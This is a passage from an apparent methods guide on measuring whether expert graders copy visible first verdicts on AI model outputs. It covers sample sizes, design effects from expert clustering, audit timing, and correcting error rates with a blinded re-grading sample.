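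These numbers are for one comparison. A team that wants to estimate copying shares separately for accepted and rejected outputs, or for two models, needs that many outputs in each group. Detecting a difference between two models' copying shares requires even more outputs.

### Why clustering raises the numbers

An expert's judgements are not independent, because some experts are strict and others lenient. Suppose each expert grades $k$ outputs in one group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same expert. The required number is then multiplied by the design effect,

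$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

*Bias in the Loop* used a design effect of 1.25 to plan its experiment. That value would raise the 1,150 outputs per group to about 1,440, and the 31 to 39.

Expert panels can fare much worse, because a few people each grade many outputs. Suppose ten experts see the verdicts, ten others do not, and $\rho$ is 0.03. Each expert would have to grade 115 outputs to reach 1,150 per group, which makes the design effect 4.4. Grading more outputs raises the design effect further, so ten experts can never supply more information than $10/0.03$, or about 333, independent judgements. Detecting the smaller effect would take at least 35 experts per group. Four experts per group and about 40 outputs would be enough to detect the larger one.

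Each expert should grade some outputs with the first verdict visible and some without it, so that her general strictness affects both groups equally and mostly cancels out. Experts still differ in how easily they are swayed, and this variation was large among Riley and colleagues' translators. Results from a few experts can therefore show how much those experts copy the first verdict, but not how much experts copy it in general.

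An expert who sees the verdict on some outputs may learn the raters' habits and apply them to outputs where the verdict is hidden. The team can protect its main results by running the audit after the blinded grading is complete. Each expert then does one more session, in which the software shows the verdict on a random half of the outputs. The comparison between outputs with shown and hidden verdicts should use only that session, since practice or fatigue may also change how experts grade late in a project.

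### What can a team rescue from an unblinded panel?

If the experts have already graded everything with the verdicts visible, the team can have fresh experts re-grade a random sample without them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) used this approach for image labels. Annotators normally saw a proposed class for each object, so the researchers collected a small set of labels without proposals and compared them with the usual labels. The proposals clearly affected the labels in some datasets, such as Pascal VOC, but had little or no effect in KITTI, a set of driving scenes. A correction made a large difference only where the comparison had found a bias, so a team should not borrow a correction from another panel.

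The blinded sample can correct the error rate for the whole set. Suppose unblinded experts overturned 14% of the verdicts on 2,000 outputs. The team draws 400 of these at random, on which the unblinded experts had overturned 13%, and the new blinded experts overturn 19%. The corrected rate is

$$14\% + (19\% - 13\%) = 20\%$$

The sample alone would give 19%, with a margin of about four percentage points either way. Using all 2,000 outputs makes the estimate more precise if the two sets of experts mostly agree. To compare models, the team should draw a sample from each model's outputs and correct each rate separately.

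The new experts should not have seen the verdicts. If nobody else is available, the original experts could re-grade after several months, but they will probably repeat some of their mistakes, as the fingerprint examiners did.

The overturned verdicts are informative even without new grading, because an expert who overturns a verdict she can see has not copied it. If copying is the only effect of seeing the raters' verdicts, blinded experts would have disagreed with the raters at least as often as the panel did. The verdicts she confirmed are harder to use, because a blinded sample can show roughly how many she copied but not which ones. It can therefore be used to correct the error rate, but not the individual labels.
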